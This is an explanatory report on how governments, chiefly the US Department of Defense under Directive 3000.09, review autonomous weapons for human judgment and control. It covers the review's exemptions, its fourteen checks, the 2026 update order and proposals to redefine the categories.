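# Government reviews of autonomous weapons as checks on human control

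## What the reviews are and what they mean by human control

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. Some are decades old, such as the guns on many warships that can track and fire at incoming missiles on their own, because a sailor would be too slow. Newer ones include drones that search an area and dive on whatever their software recognises as a target. Diplomats have discussed such weapons since 2014 under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular arms. They still have no agreed definition, according to the *Defense Primer* (2026) from the Congressional Research Service, the research arm of the US Congress. They also have not produced a test that a weapon must pass to count as being under human control.

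Some governments check autonomous weapons against written criteria before developing or using them. No international test sets how much of a decision to use force must stay with a person, and these criteria are the closest thing to one.

### From design to use

A weapon usually starts as a stated military need. Engineers develop a concept and test the riskiest technology, and then a military service commits to a full design, a step known in US rules as formal development. Contractors build prototypes, and testers try them first under the developers' control and later in the hands of ordinary troops. The weapon is fielded when units receive it for real operations. Under the US Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), a prototype put into operational use also counts as fielded.

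Suppose an army wants a drone that flies to a certain valley, looks for one model of tank and strikes any it finds. The drone would go through three kinds of check.

One is the legal weapons review. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires a state party that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The state's lawyers check whether a treaty bans the weapon outright, whether the weapon causes needless suffering, and whether it can be aimed at a military target. The article doesn't prescribe a procedure or require the state to publish the result. Britain is a party to the protocol and the United States is not, but the Pentagon's directive requires legal reviews of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, with particular attention to the law of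 war.

No treaty specifies an amount of human control, so a lawyer reviewing a weapon considers human control only indirectly. If a drone cannot tell a tank in battle from one whose crew is surrendering, its lawful use depends on what the person launching it knows about the area. The lawyer might approve the drone on the condition that this person knows enough. The commander must still judge, at the time, whether a particular launch is lawful.

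Engineers do the technical testing. Verification checks that a system matches its specification, validation checks that it does what its users need, and test and evaluation puts it through trials and judges the results. The directive requires this work to give "sufficient confidence" that the weapon will function against an enemy who adapts to it. The work must also show with sufficient confidence that the weapon will finish its engagements within the time and area its commander intended or, if it can't, will stop or request instructions from the operator. For the drone, engineers have to find out whether it stays in the valley. Testing continues after fielding because a software update can change how the weapon behaves.

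A government may not want a weapon even if it is lawful and works well, and it makes that judgment through policy approval. In the United States, this takes the form of the senior review, which applies to autonomous weapons outside a short list of exemptions. Three top officials must approve the weapon before formal development: the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who is the country's second-highest military officer. Three must approve it again before fielding, when the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the under secretary for research and engineering.

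The senior review depends heavily on the lawyers and the engineers. Officials need a preliminary legal review and a test plan for the earlier approval, and a completed legal review and test results for the later one. They also judge directly whether the people who plan and launch an attack keep enough control over the decision.

### The four texts

The written criteria sit mainly in four documents, which differ a good deal in force.

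| Text | Issuer | Date | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* | US Department of Defense | November 2012; reissued 25 January 2023 | Binds the department's own organisations |
| JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence* | UK Ministry of Defence | November 2024 | Binds the ministry and the armed forces as internal direction |
| Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy | US State Department, with endorsing states | 2023 | Political commitment without legal force |
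| Principles of Responsible Use, in NATO's artificial intelligence strategy | NATO's member states | October 2021 | Political commitment without legal force |

None of them is a treaty or a statute. The directive and JSP 936 are orders from a ministry to its own staff, and the ministry can rewrite them. The declaration is a promise with no legal force, which 58 states had endorsed by late November 2024, according to the Congressional Research Service.

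The directive is also the only one written specifically about weapons. JSP 936 and NATO's principles cover artificial intelligence across defence, from logistics to targeting, and the declaration covers military AI and autonomy in general. The directive's categories depend on what the operator does, not on whether the weapon uses AI. A weapon with simple, hand-written software can therefore be autonomous, and one that uses machine learning extensively can fall outside the term.

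Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official in charge of the 2023 reissue, called it "not a major policy change" on the day of its release (Breaking Defense, 2023). Human Rights Watch (2023), which campaigns for a ban on such weapons, agreed that the new text did not radically alter the old one, and found that it kept some of the old text's significant loopholes.

### Judgment and control

Australia's coalition partners use three different policy formulas for human control, all based on the same law, according to an article on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional education site. The US directive requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of ...". Its glossary defines about seventeen other terms but not this one.

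The fullest official account of "appropriate" human judgment is in a white paper that the US government submitted to the UN talks in August 2018. The white paper, as quoted by the Congressional Research Service, describes the term as "flexible" because no single level of human judgment suits every context. The right level can vary with the weapon, the domain and type of warfare and the circumstances of the operation, and even between functions of one weapon. As the research service explains the policy, judgment means human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon, and doesn't require manual control. A commander who studies a valley, confirms that only enemy armour is there and sends in a drone for twenty minutes has exercised such judgment, even though nobody will see a tank before the drone hits it.

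A British campaign group, also called Article 36, brought the phrase "meaningful human control" into use in 2013, and many governments and organisations that want a treaty have adopted it. This phrase also has no agreed definition. Its advocates generally want a person to understand the weapon and its surroundings well enough to foresee what it will do, to limit its targets and where and for how long it operates, and to be able to step in.

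American officials preferred the word "judgment" to "control." They argued in a 2018 paper that an operator could control every function of a weapon and still press the approval button by reflex each time the machine proposed a strike. Such an operator would exercise almost no judgment. This is a good argument against any rule that measures control by button presses. It is weaker against the fuller idea of meaningful control, which already includes understanding the situation.

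British policy aims for meaningful human control but allows nearly as much latitude as American policy. The means of achieving that control is "context-appropriate human involvement". The Ministry of Defence explained in its 2022 policy paper *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* that this could be real-time supervision by a person, or control exercised beforehand by setting the system's operating limits. If setting limits beforehand is enough, the twenty-minute drone could satisfy British policy as well as American. The two policies differ more clearly in what they prohibit. The British paper rules out weapons that identify, select and attack targets without context-appropriate human involvement, whereas the American directive, as Horowitz told Breaking Defense, "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system".

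Both governments have a practical reason to keep the standard flexible. Requiring a person to approve every shot would disable a ship's missile defences, but a rule loose enough for missile defence would be far too loose for a drone over a town. However, if the right level of judgment depends on everything about the weapon and its use, neither phrase is enough to settle a disputed case. To tell whether the drone meets the standard, an outsider would also need to know what the reviewing officials decided and on what grounds.

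### The "human in the loop" misreading

Much public discussion reduces the subject to whether a human is "in the loop". The Congressional Research Service matches such terms to the directive's categories. A human is in the loop of a semi-autonomous weapon, which engages only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. A human is on the loop when the weapon selects its own targets but an operator can watch and halt it. A human is out of the loop when the weapon selects and engages targets with no further intervention.

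The imagined drone is an autonomous weapon under the directive, even though a person picked the valley, the hour and the type of target. Its operator chose a model of tank, which the directive's glossary expressly excludes from the meaning of "specific target group". One particular formation of tanks would qualify. If the operator can call off the drone mid-attack, a human is on the loop. Otherwise, no human is in the loop or on it.

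The directive does not require a human in the loop, and the phrase does not appear in it. Such a requirement would make the senior review pointless, because that review decides which weapons may select targets without an operator. Yet *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a report by the Washington news outlet NOTUS, quotes a Defense Department official as saying in June 2026 that the department maintains in the directive that "a human operator has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities". The statement is defensible in a loose sense, since some person activates every weapon, and the official added that the operator and the chain of command remain responsible for lawful use. But it is wrong in the ordinary sense of the phrase, and a reader who relied on it would take approval under the directive as proof that a person chooses each target.

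The gap between the two readings also matters outside the Pentagon. In February and March 2026, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, the Pentagon took coercive action against the AI company Anthropic for rejecting contract changes that would have removed safeguards against the use of its models in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. Congress has since considered writing a human role into law. The Senate's draft of the annual defence bill, as it stood in June, would forbid the military to plan attacks with AI without "appropriate levels of human judgment". NOTUS noted that the draft did not specify what that judgment would involve, so the law would leave open the same question as the directive.

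### Which US text is in force

President Trump ordered a new version of the directive on 5 June 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Secretary of War, the administration's additional title for the Secretary of Defense, 90 days to issue the update, until 3 September. The memorandum also requires a review of the directive every year. *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, points out that this gives the directive a fixed revision cycle for the first time.

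The memorandum gives few details about the content of the update. The new text must fit a general policy of faster adoption, which includes "eliminating unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", and a policy that military AI be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. The memorandum defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action as needed. An operator who watches a group of drones and recalls them after a mistake has that ability, even if the operator chose none of their targets. The memorandum does not mention human judgment over the use of force, which is central to the existing directive.

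The combination worried some in Congress. Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, wrote to the Pentagon that the 90-day deadline raised serious questions about whether anyone had analysed the risks to American troops, and asked for answers by 26 June. Horowitz, who had left government by then, was less worried and told NOTUS that he trusted the military to want reliable weapons, and that the 2023 text was drafted to adapt to new technology.

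It is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued the update. On 24 July, *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) was still arguing over what it should contain. On 13 August, the Department of War's official list of directives, *DoW Issuances*, still dated Directive 3000.09 to 25 January 2023. No newer text had come to light by early December 2026, three months after the deadline, though one may exist. By law, the secretary must notify the congressional defence committees of any change within 30 days and explain the reasons for it. The 2023 wording is the latest confirmed US text, and anyone relying on a particular paragraph can check the Pentagon's list for a replacement.

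### Four questions for each criterion

Criteria in documents like these can sound stricter than they are. Readers can better judge how much each one demands by asking who checks what, on what evidence, and against what threshold.

The directive requires, for example, that a weapon's design minimise the probability and consequences of failures. To check this, officials mainly assess the risk of unintended engagements, meaning force used against people or objects that nobody meant to target. Before formal development, the evidence consists of a design and a set of plans. By the time of fielding, there should be test results.

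The Department of Defense's glossary defines "minimise" as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", and expressly not as achieving the lowest possible risk. The directive sets no figure for "acceptable". It leaves minimum thresholds of risk and reliability to work overseen by the under secretary for research and engineering, who is also one of the three officials who approve the weapon for development. The working group that advises these three officials consists entirely of federal employees and serving members of the armed forces.

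## Deciding whether a weapon needs the US senior review

The service or agency developing a weapon must first decide whether it needs the senior review. The 2023 directive includes a one-page flowchart for making this decision, which the 2012 version lacked. The chart starts with a proposal for formal development or fielding and has four questions. If the answer to any of them is yes, the weapon goes through the ordinary acquisition process without a senior review. If all four answers are no, the weapon goes to the senior officials, and the service may not develop or field it if they refuse approval.

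Two invented weapons show how to decide whether a review is needed. The first is an anti-armour loitering munition, a small drone with a built-in warhead that can circle before diving on a target. In its column mode, the operator picks out a particular column of armoured vehicles on reconnaissance video and launches the munition at it. In its search mode, the operator draws a box of 10 square kilometres on a map, chooses a model of tank and gives the munition 30 minutes to find and attack one. The operator can call off the attack in either mode. The second weapon is a base-defence gun that picks out and shoots down incoming drones while a soldier watches a screen and can stop it.

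### What falls outside the directive

The flowchart is only for weapons that the directive covers. The directive binds the Department of Defense alone, so it doesn't apply to the CIA or to law enforcement and border control, as Human Rights Watch pointed out. It also excludes seven classes of system:

- cyber capabilities
- unarmed platforms (vehicles, ships and aircraft without weapons)
- unguided munitions
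- munitions that an operator guides manually, for instance by laser or wire
- mines
- unexploded ordnance
- autonomous or semi-autonomous systems that are not weapon systems

Some of these exclusions are easy to explain. An unguided shell doesn't select targets, and a soldier steers a wire-guided missile. The reason for excluding cyber capabilities is less obvious, because a program that found and disabled enemy computers by itself would fit many people's idea of an autonomous weapon. According to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), the Pentagon said that the 2012 directive had also left out cyber systems and that a number of other policies apply to them. Software that only recommends targets to a person may also be excluded, on the grounds that it is not a weapon.

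The directive excludes unarmed surveillance drones, even those that navigate and spot vehicles by themselves, but the exclusion ends once somebody arms them. Critics had complained that early armed drones escaped proper review because the military first deployed them unarmed. Human Rights Watch thought the 2023 rules on modified weapons could be an answer to this.

Early research doesn't need a senior review either. Horowitz told reporters in 2023 that the directive did not cover the science and technology phase, which includes laboratory work, early prototypes and field experiments. Breaking Defense reported that even the most advanced American autonomous programmes, including the Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft and the Navy's Sea Hunter ship, were still in that phase at the time. The army could therefore build the munition's search mode and fly it in experiments before anyone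 had to decide whether it needed approval.

### Who selects the target

Whether a weapon counts as semi-autonomous then depends on who selects the target. A semi-autonomous weapon can find and track vehicles, point them out to the operator, rank the ones the operator has chosen, time its shot and steer itself to the target. The operator only has to decide which individual targets or specific target groups to attack.

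Autonomy in functions other than target selection doesn't affect whether a weapon needs the review. Gregory Allen's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* (CSIS, 2022) gives the example of a hypersonic missile that optimises its own flight path. Israel's Harpy drone, by contrast, does select its own targets. It can circle over a region for up to nine hours, wait for signals that match its library of enemy radars and dive on the source, all with decades-old technology.

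Column mode is semi-autonomous because the operator selects a particular formation, and the munition may choose which vehicle in it to hit. Search mode is autonomous because a model of tank is not a "specific target group". The 2012 directive used that phrase without defining it, which caused considerable confusion. Paul Scharre, who led the Pentagon working group that drafted the 2012 directive, called the new definition the most significant clarification in the reissued text (*DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*, 2023).

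Homing missiles that lock on after launch are harder to classify. An operator picks out a ship and fires, and the missile's seeker switches on only when the missile is close. The directive counts such a missile as semi-autonomous if troops use tactics and procedures that maximize the chance that the seeker will detect only the chosen targets. A presentation by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2015) explained that homing missiles generally have a narrow field of view and little ability to loiter and search, so the person who launches one at a specific target still controls what it destroys. The category therefore depends partly on how troops use the missile. If they fired it into a busy strait on a vague report, the missile would in effect be selecting its own target.

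The two-mode munition's column mode doesn't exempt it from the senior review. A semi-autonomous weapon is exempt only if it has no mode that its developers intend to be autonomous, and the directive explicitly requires approval for weapons with both semi-autonomous and autonomous modes. The army could skip the review if it dropped search mode from the design.

### The exemptions for autonomous weapons

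Besides purely semi-autonomous weapons, paragraph 1.2.d of the directive exempts three kinds of autonomous weapon.

The base-defence exemption covers operator-supervised weapons that protect installations, vehicles, ships or aircraft with people inside. The weapons may select and engage only "materiel", the military term for equipment rather than people, and must be for local defence against attacks that are time-critical or involve too many threats at once.

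The uncrewed-vehicle exemption covers operator-supervised weapons that defend remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles and vessels on operations. Here again, the weapons may target only materiel. The remaining exemption covers weapons that apply only non-lethal, non-kinetic force to materiel, such as some forms of electronic attack. These weapons don't need a supervising operator to qualify.

Small changes to the base's gun can move it in or out of these exemptions:

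| Proposed weapon | Senior review? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Gun at a staffed base, with a soldier who can stop it | No | Base defence |
| The same gun on a hill several kilometres from the base, linked by network | No | Base defence, as widened in 2023 |
| The same gun on an uncrewed supply vessel on operations | No | Defence of uncrewed vehicles, added in 2023 |
| The same gun at a depot where nobody works | Yes | No personnel, and a depot is not a vehicle |
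| The same gun, also set to fire at people near the fence | Yes | People are not materiel |
| The same gun, with no way for an operator to stop it | Yes | No operator supervision |
| A jammer that picks out drones and cuts their radio links by itself | No | Non-lethal, non-kinetic force against materiel |

The exempt weapons skip only the senior officials' approval. They still need a legal review and testing, and they must meet the directive's general standard on human judgment.

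Some people inside the Pentagon have applied the "human in the loop" misreading even to exempt weapons. In February 2021, a colonel in the Pentagon's office for countering small drones said that existing policy required a human to authorise an engagement at some point. Allen responded in an article for CSIS that the directive expressly exempted the kind of defence the colonel was responsible for developing. Kahn (2023) writes in *Decoding the Defense Department's Updated Directive on Autonomous Weapons* that some department leaders treated the review as a de facto barrier to autonomous weapons.

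The base-defence exemption was narrower in the Department of Defense's 2012 text, which exempted only static defence of manned installations and onboard defence of manned platforms. People were therefore close to the weapon and, as Scharre observed, could shut it down by hand if it malfunctioned. The 2023 text also exempts networked defence, in which the weapon is somewhere else. Breaking Defense reported that if the network fails, the weapon may still fire even though its remote supervisor can neither see what is happening nor give orders. This could save lives if an enemy jams the network before a missile attack, but it could also kill people if the weapon fires in error, as Patriot launchers did in 2003.

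The glossary gives some grounds for a stricter reading. An operator-supervised weapon must let operators stop an engagement even when the weapon fails, and the glossary lists degraded communications among the causes of failure. Although the directive doesn't state this explicitly, an official could conclude that a gun whose supervisor loses all control when the link drops isn't operator-supervised and doesn't qualify.

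The uncrewed-vehicle exemption is looser still, because it isn't limited to local defence or to time-critical and saturation attacks. Zachary Kallenborn, a policy fellow at George Mason University, told Breaking Defense that a lot depends on the word "defending". He imagined a robot dog that carries supplies and has an autonomous cannon to protect itself. If it wandered near an enemy tank formation, it could fight the tanks without any senior official having approved the cannon. Although the exemption doesn't allow it to target people, tanks usually have crews inside.

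The same argument might exempt the loitering munition. Suppose the army proposed a version with only the search mode, to protect its uncrewed scout vehicles by hunting any tanks nearby. It might qualify because an operator could call it off and tanks are materiel. A sceptical official could answer that hunting across 10 square kilometres for half an hour is an attack rather than defence, but the exemption sets no limit on distance or time that would settle the question.

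### When a modified weapon needs a new review

A senior approval covers the weapon that the officials reviewed and versions that aren't substantially different. A modified version needs both rounds of review again if any of five things "substantially differ" enough to take it outside the scope of the approval:

- the system's algorithms
- its intended missions
- its intended operating environments
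- its intended targets
- the countermeasures that the enemy is likely to use

Scharre considered this one of the most consequential additions of 2023. The directive doesn't define "substantially", so whether a weapon needs the review depends a good deal on how broadly the officials worded their approval.

Suppose the senior reviewers approved search mode for one model of tank in open desert. Adding mobile rocket launchers to the target list would change the intended targets, and adapting the munition for farmland, with tractors and villages, would change the environment. If the enemy started to put out inflatable tanks, the expected countermeasures would change even though the army had not altered the munition. It is unclear whether the munition would then need a new review, because the rule applies to modified versions and variants. A separate rule requires commanders to use a weapon in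 a manner consistent with its design, testing and approval.

A weapon that has never had a senior review needs one when a modification makes it autonomous, unless an exemption applies. If the army had used a column-only munition for ten years and then added search mode through a software update, senior officials would have to review the updated munition. Kahn saw this as a way to keep up with technology that develops in cycles, since autonomy is often added to weapons already in service.

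Machine learning makes the rule harder to apply. When conditions change, a recognition model's performance can decline unless developers retrain it on new data. Before the 2023 reissue, Allen warned in the CSIS article that requiring a full review after every retraining could make an already very difficult process impossible to complete. Allen suggested that the senior officials approve the procedures for producing new training data and testing updates, and state in advance which new features would require another senior review. Car regulators handle software updates in a similar way.

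The 2023 directive neither adopts nor rules out this proposal. It covers changes to algorithms but doesn't mention retraining. If the officials approved only one version of the munition's tank-recognition software, a retrained version could need a new review. If they approved a retraining procedure, the army might update the software for years without another review.

### Who decides, and the weight of intention

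The organisation that wants the weapon is the first to decide whether it needs the review, because the directive requires the heads of the military departments, Special Operations Command and the defence agencies to submit any autonomous weapon that needs approval. They can ask the Autonomous Weapon Systems Working Group for advice, but the directive doesn't require this. Horowitz told Breaking Defense that the group puts together the "paper package" that senior leaders use to decide. Human Rights Watch still wanted more clarity about who determines whether a weapon needs the review.

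The directive requires a written record when a service claims an exemption. The under secretary for acquisition and sustainment must ensure that the Pentagon's acquisition guidance includes this duty, and the service should record its reasoning before formal development and again before fielding. Scharre explained that under the 2012 directive, a weapon could pass through the acquisition system without anyone having to consider whether it needed the review. The new duty in effect adds that step. However, the current directive doesn't specify who signs the record or what evidence must support it, and it doesn't require the service to send a copy to the officials who would otherwise have reviewed the weapon.

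The document records a claim about the weapon's intended use. The directive defines an autonomous weapon by what it "can" do, but it defines a semi-autonomous weapon by what it "is intended to" engage and exempts weapons "intended to be used" in certain ways. An engineer can test whether a munition is able to search a defined area for tanks, but not whether the army intends to let it.

The army could therefore avoid the review by leaving the search software in the munition, omitting search mode from the manual and training, and recording the weapon as semi-autonomous. Tan wrote that some existing weapons can already operate fully autonomously and are semi-autonomous only because of doctrine and policy. One of Tan's examples is the Altius, a drone made by the American company Anduril. It can carry out a whole mission by itself, but Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator makes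 the final decision to attack. That may be a good way to use the drone, but it means that the drone's classification depends on a restriction that someone could later lift.

Scharre, who helped write the directive, argued that officials should consider an autonomous weapon's intended use because the way troops use it can affect its safety and lawfulness. He was commenting on the checks within the senior review, but the argument also applies to deciding which weapons need that review. A rule based on capability alone could require review of ordinary homing missiles, because troops could fire many types of them without a chosen target.

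The directive also requires the military to keep to the stated intention later. Combatant commanders, who run US operations in a region or a field such as cyber, must ensure that nobody uses or modifies a weapon in a way that falls outside the exemptions without specific approval. A unit that switched on the munition's dormant search mode in wartime would break the directive unless senior officials had approved that use or waived the review. According to Human Rights Watch, a Pentagon official told campaigners in January 2023 that the department was "constantly having conversations" about which weapons should go to review.

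These constraints are real, but they rely on the Pentagon to enforce them on itself. By 2019 it had not required any weapon to go through the review. That could mean the services had built nothing that needed review, or that they had classified such weapons as something else.

### The 2026 proposals to redefine the categories

The presidential order to update the directive prompted proposals to change these distinctions. *Defining Autonomy*, a CSIS paper by Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande, makes the most ambitious proposal. It would define an autonomous weapon as any agent that can select and engage targets without further human intervention, whether the agent is part of a munition or is software that commands munitions and directs the force.

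They argue that the existing definition already depends on function, but that people apply it only to the drone or missile. In a networked force, software may combine the sensor feeds, assign the targets and decide when to strike, while the munition flies where the software sends it. If such software picked the column for the loitering munition, a review of the munition alone would not cover the most important decision. ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, an interview with Horowitz, similarly treated generals' excessive trust in their dashboards as a greater danger than killer drones.

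The directive's existing text already deals with part of this problem by defining an operator as a person, so a munition that attacks a column chosen by software isn't semi-autonomous. The CSIS definition proposed by Bondar and Mande would go much further, covering any agent in the military whose actions can lead to a kill or to destruction, which could bring in a great deal of planning software. They also want the United States to move faster on autonomy, but they don't explain how a review by three senior officials would cope with the extra work. Their account of the competition is also inconsistent. They write that nobody has fielded true end-to-end autonomy on a drone, and later that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems.

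Tan, writing in the online journal Just Security, would keep the present categories and clarify them. Tan's main example is a brigade that sends a drone swarm against a particular formation of tanks that reconnaissance detected 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered for cover. It is unclear whether the swarm may then search the area for individual tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation. Tan thinks that such a search would arguably break the link to the original human decision, and that it could be hard to hold the commander responsible if the swarm violated the law of war.

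Column mode has this weakness. It starts as an attack on vehicles that a person selected, but if the munition keeps searching after the column breaks up, it works much as it would in search mode. The update could extend the directive's rule about stopping or asking for instructions to cover a group that has scattered, though Tan asks only for a clearer definition.

Tan also wants the Pentagon to decide how to classify AI agents that plan operations and propose courses of action. Gallego raised a related concern in the June letter, asking how the new directive would prevent friendly fire from autonomous weapons, semi-autonomous weapons and targeting recommendations. Neither Tan nor CSIS proposed changing the exemptions, so even if the Pentagon adopted both sets of proposals, a weapon "defending" an uncrewed vehicle could still be exempt from the senior review.

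## The fourteen checks in the US senior review

A service that wants to develop an autonomous weapon that no exemption covers sends a request to the under secretary of defense for policy. The Department of Defense's 2023 directive lists seven things that senior officials must verify before formal development and seven more before fielding. The loitering munition's search mode, which looks for one model of tank inside a box on the map, would have to pass all fourteen checks.

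### The officials and their advisers

A weapon needs approval from three officials before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both decisions. The third official is the under secretary for research and engineering in the first decision and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment in the second. Any of the three can stop a weapon unless the deputy secretary of defense waives the review. The directive has no procedure for settling disagreements among them.

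The approving officials change between the two stages because of a Pentagon reorganization. Under the Department of Defense's 2012 text, the policy under secretary, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs and a single under secretary for acquisition, technology and logistics approved weapons at both stages. The Pentagon split that last office in 2018, and Scharre explains that the 2023 text divided its duties between the two successors. The under secretary who oversees the minimum thresholds of risk and reliability therefore approves a weapon before anyone has test results to compare with those thresholds. By the time the results arrive, the decision has passed to the under secretary in charge of buying and maintaining equipment.

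The Autonomous Weapon Systems Working Group helps the officials with both reviews. Its members represent the three under secretaries, the general counsel, the chief digital and artificial intelligence officer, the director of operational test and evaluation, and four parts of the Joint Staff, including the chairman's lawyers. Scharre points out that the group doesn't make decisions, and that such broad membership is fairly typical in the Pentagon. The director of operational test and evaluation, who oversees trials under realistic conditions, can therefore advise through the group but doesn't vote on whether to approve the weapon.

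A service can also ask the group to identify problems with a weapon and advise on fixing them. This should help engineers correct a weak design early, but it also means that the people advising the senior officials may already have advised the service on getting its weapon approved. In Breaking Defense's *DoD’s clarified AI policy flashes ‘green light’ for robotic weapons* (2023), Zachary Kallenborn, the policy fellow who worried about armed robot dogs, said the group seemed useful because the issues are technical and depend on context. But he said a lot would depend on who sat on it and how the Pentagon used it.

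### The two lists side by side

The numbers in brackets show each check's place in the directive's two lists, paragraphs 4.1.c and 4.1.d.

| Subject | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgment | The design incorporates what commanders and operators need to exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over force, given the planned use (1) | Capabilities, interfaces, doctrine, tactics and training "have been demonstrated" to allow that judgment, along with careful and lawful use (1) |
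| Time, area and other limits | The design keeps engagements within the limits that commanders and operators intend, or else stops or asks an operator (2) | No separate check |
| Risk to non-targets | The design and the plan for its use account for risks to people and objects that are not targets (3) | No separate check |
| Failures | The design minimises the probability and consequences of failures (4) | Safety, anti-tamper and cyber protections are in place, and so is a monitoring regime (2) |
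| Testing | Plans exist for testing under realistic conditions (5) | Tests assess performance under realistic conditions and have shown that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly (3) |
| Training | No separate check | Operators and commanders have and use adequate training, tactics and doctrine (4) |
| Interfaces | No separate check | Trained operators can readily understand the weapon, see its status and switch its functions on and off (5) |
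| AI principles, for weapons with AI | Plans exist to ensure consistency with the department's principles (6) | Deployment and use will be consistent with the principles (6) |
| Law | A preliminary legal review is complete (7) | A legal review is complete (7) |

For development, it is enough that the design "incorporates" the necessary capabilities, but they must "have been demonstrated" before fielding.

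However, only two of the seven fielding checks require a demonstration, one about human judgment and the other about reprogramming. The main testing check requires tests that "assess" the weapon's performance and reliability, but it doesn't require the weapon to do well in them. The Department of Defense's press release on the new text, *DoD Announces Update to DoD Directive 3000.09, 'Autonomy In Weapon Systems'* (2023), described a stricter rule, under which the weapon must have "demonstrated appropriate performance". Officials would be unlikely to approve a weapon that had failed its tests, but the directive lets them decide what counts as failing.

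Nor does the directive list the documents or trials that would satisfy each check. Reviewers have to decide what evidence to ask for.

### Human judgment over force

Before development, the evidence on human judgment might be a detailed account of how a unit would plan an attack with the munition. It could cover who chooses the search area, what that person knows about it, what the screen shows after launch and when the operator could still call off the attack. Before fielding, the Pentagon could run an exercise to see whether ordinary soldiers choosing search areas under time pressure reject the unsuitable ones.

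Both checks are about whether the weapon and its procedures *allow* people to use judgment. An exercise can show that soldiers are able to do so, but not that they will after weeks of combat. A weapon could pass both checks and still be used by an operator who approves every strike by reflex, like the one American officials described in 2018.

The only threshold is the word "appropriate", which American officials deliberately left flexible. Tan lists factors for a reviewer to consider in applying it, including the time available to engage and the ways the weapon might fail, but these factors don't establish how much human judgment is enough.

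Human Rights Watch objected that neither version of the directive makes clear who determines the appropriate level of human judgment. For weapons that go through the senior review, the three officials do, because they must verify that the weapon meets the standard. The directive is less clear about who decides for exempt weapons, which must meet the same standard.

The fielding check also covers the law of war, safety rules and rules of engagement (a military's orders on when its troops may use force). The rules of engagement for a future war may not exist yet, so officials must also consider any "reasonably expected to be applicable".

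### Limits of time and area

The design must keep engagements within the intended time and area and within other relevant limits, which might include weather or terrain. If the system can't do this, it must stop or ask an operator.

For the search mode, engineers could show that the munition stores the boundaries of the box before launch, carries a clock and has a second way to find its position if the enemy jams satellite navigation. They would also have to explain what it does when the 30 minutes run out, such as disarming its warhead and crashing in a place the operator chose beforehand.

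Scharre concluded that, under this rule, the department cannot field autonomous weapons that are unbounded in time and geography. Human Rights Watch, which criticised much of the new text, called the added constraint a positive development. But the people who use the weapon set the limits, and the directive sets no maximum. A commander who intended a search of 1,000 square kilometres over several days would also have set a limit, and reviewers would have to use the other checks to judge whether it was reasonable.

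Officials apply this check to a design before they know who will command the weapon or in which war, so they have to infer the commander's intentions from the plans for using the weapon.

Developers can satisfy the rule on stopping or asking by building a weapon that does either. A munition with a working radio link can send a picture to its operator and wait for a reply, but one without a link can only stop. A weapon that reliably stops can therefore pass without ever giving a person the chance to reconsider.

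The munition also has to recognise when it has left its limits. If an enemy broadcasts false navigation signals, the munition may calculate that it is still inside the box when it is over a village five kilometres away. The directive lists such spoofing as a cause of failure, so reviewers would have to address it under the check on failures.

The fielding list has no separate check on the limits on time and area. A careful official would still look for evidence of these limits in the test results, since the directive's general policy on testing covers them. However, the three officials must explicitly address them only while the weapon is still a design.

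### Risk to non-targets

Before development, officials must also verify that the weapon's design and the plan for its use together account for risks to anyone or anything that isn't a target. The directive lists the weapon's logic for selecting and engaging targets among the things to examine. Scharre considers this an important addition, because much of the concern about autonomous weapons is that they might attack unintended targets.

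Reviewers of the search mode could ask what else in the area might resemble the chosen tank, such as bulldozers, friendly tanks of the same model, or wrecks that civilians are stripping for parts. They could also ask what confidence level the software must reach before it attacks, and whether the munition moves on if the software doesn't reach it. The plan for use matters as much as the software, since an army can reduce the risk by using the munition only where reconnaissance has found no civilians.

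The directive requires the design and plan to "account for" these risks, "consistent with commander and operator intent". Developers could account for the risk to bulldozers by training the software on more pictures of them, warning operators to avoid construction sites, or measuring the risk and telling commanders about it. The directive sets no limit on how much risk may remain. The law of war restricts it by forbidding attacks likely to cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military advantage, but a commander has to apply that rule to each attack.

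The review before fielding has no equivalent of this check either. If trials showed that the munition confuses bulldozers with tanks far more often than its designers predicted, the officials would have to address the problem through the checks on testing, law or human judgment.

### Failures and testing

The directive defines failure broadly to include human error, coding mistakes, jamming, decoys and unanticipated situations on the battlefield. At the first stage, the evidence could be an analysis of how each might cause an unintended engagement and how the design would respond. At the second, officials must verify that the protections exist, for example by having friendly hackers try to break into the munition. A system for monitoring the weapon in service must also be in place. The threshold is again an "acceptable" level of risk, which the directive doesn't specify.

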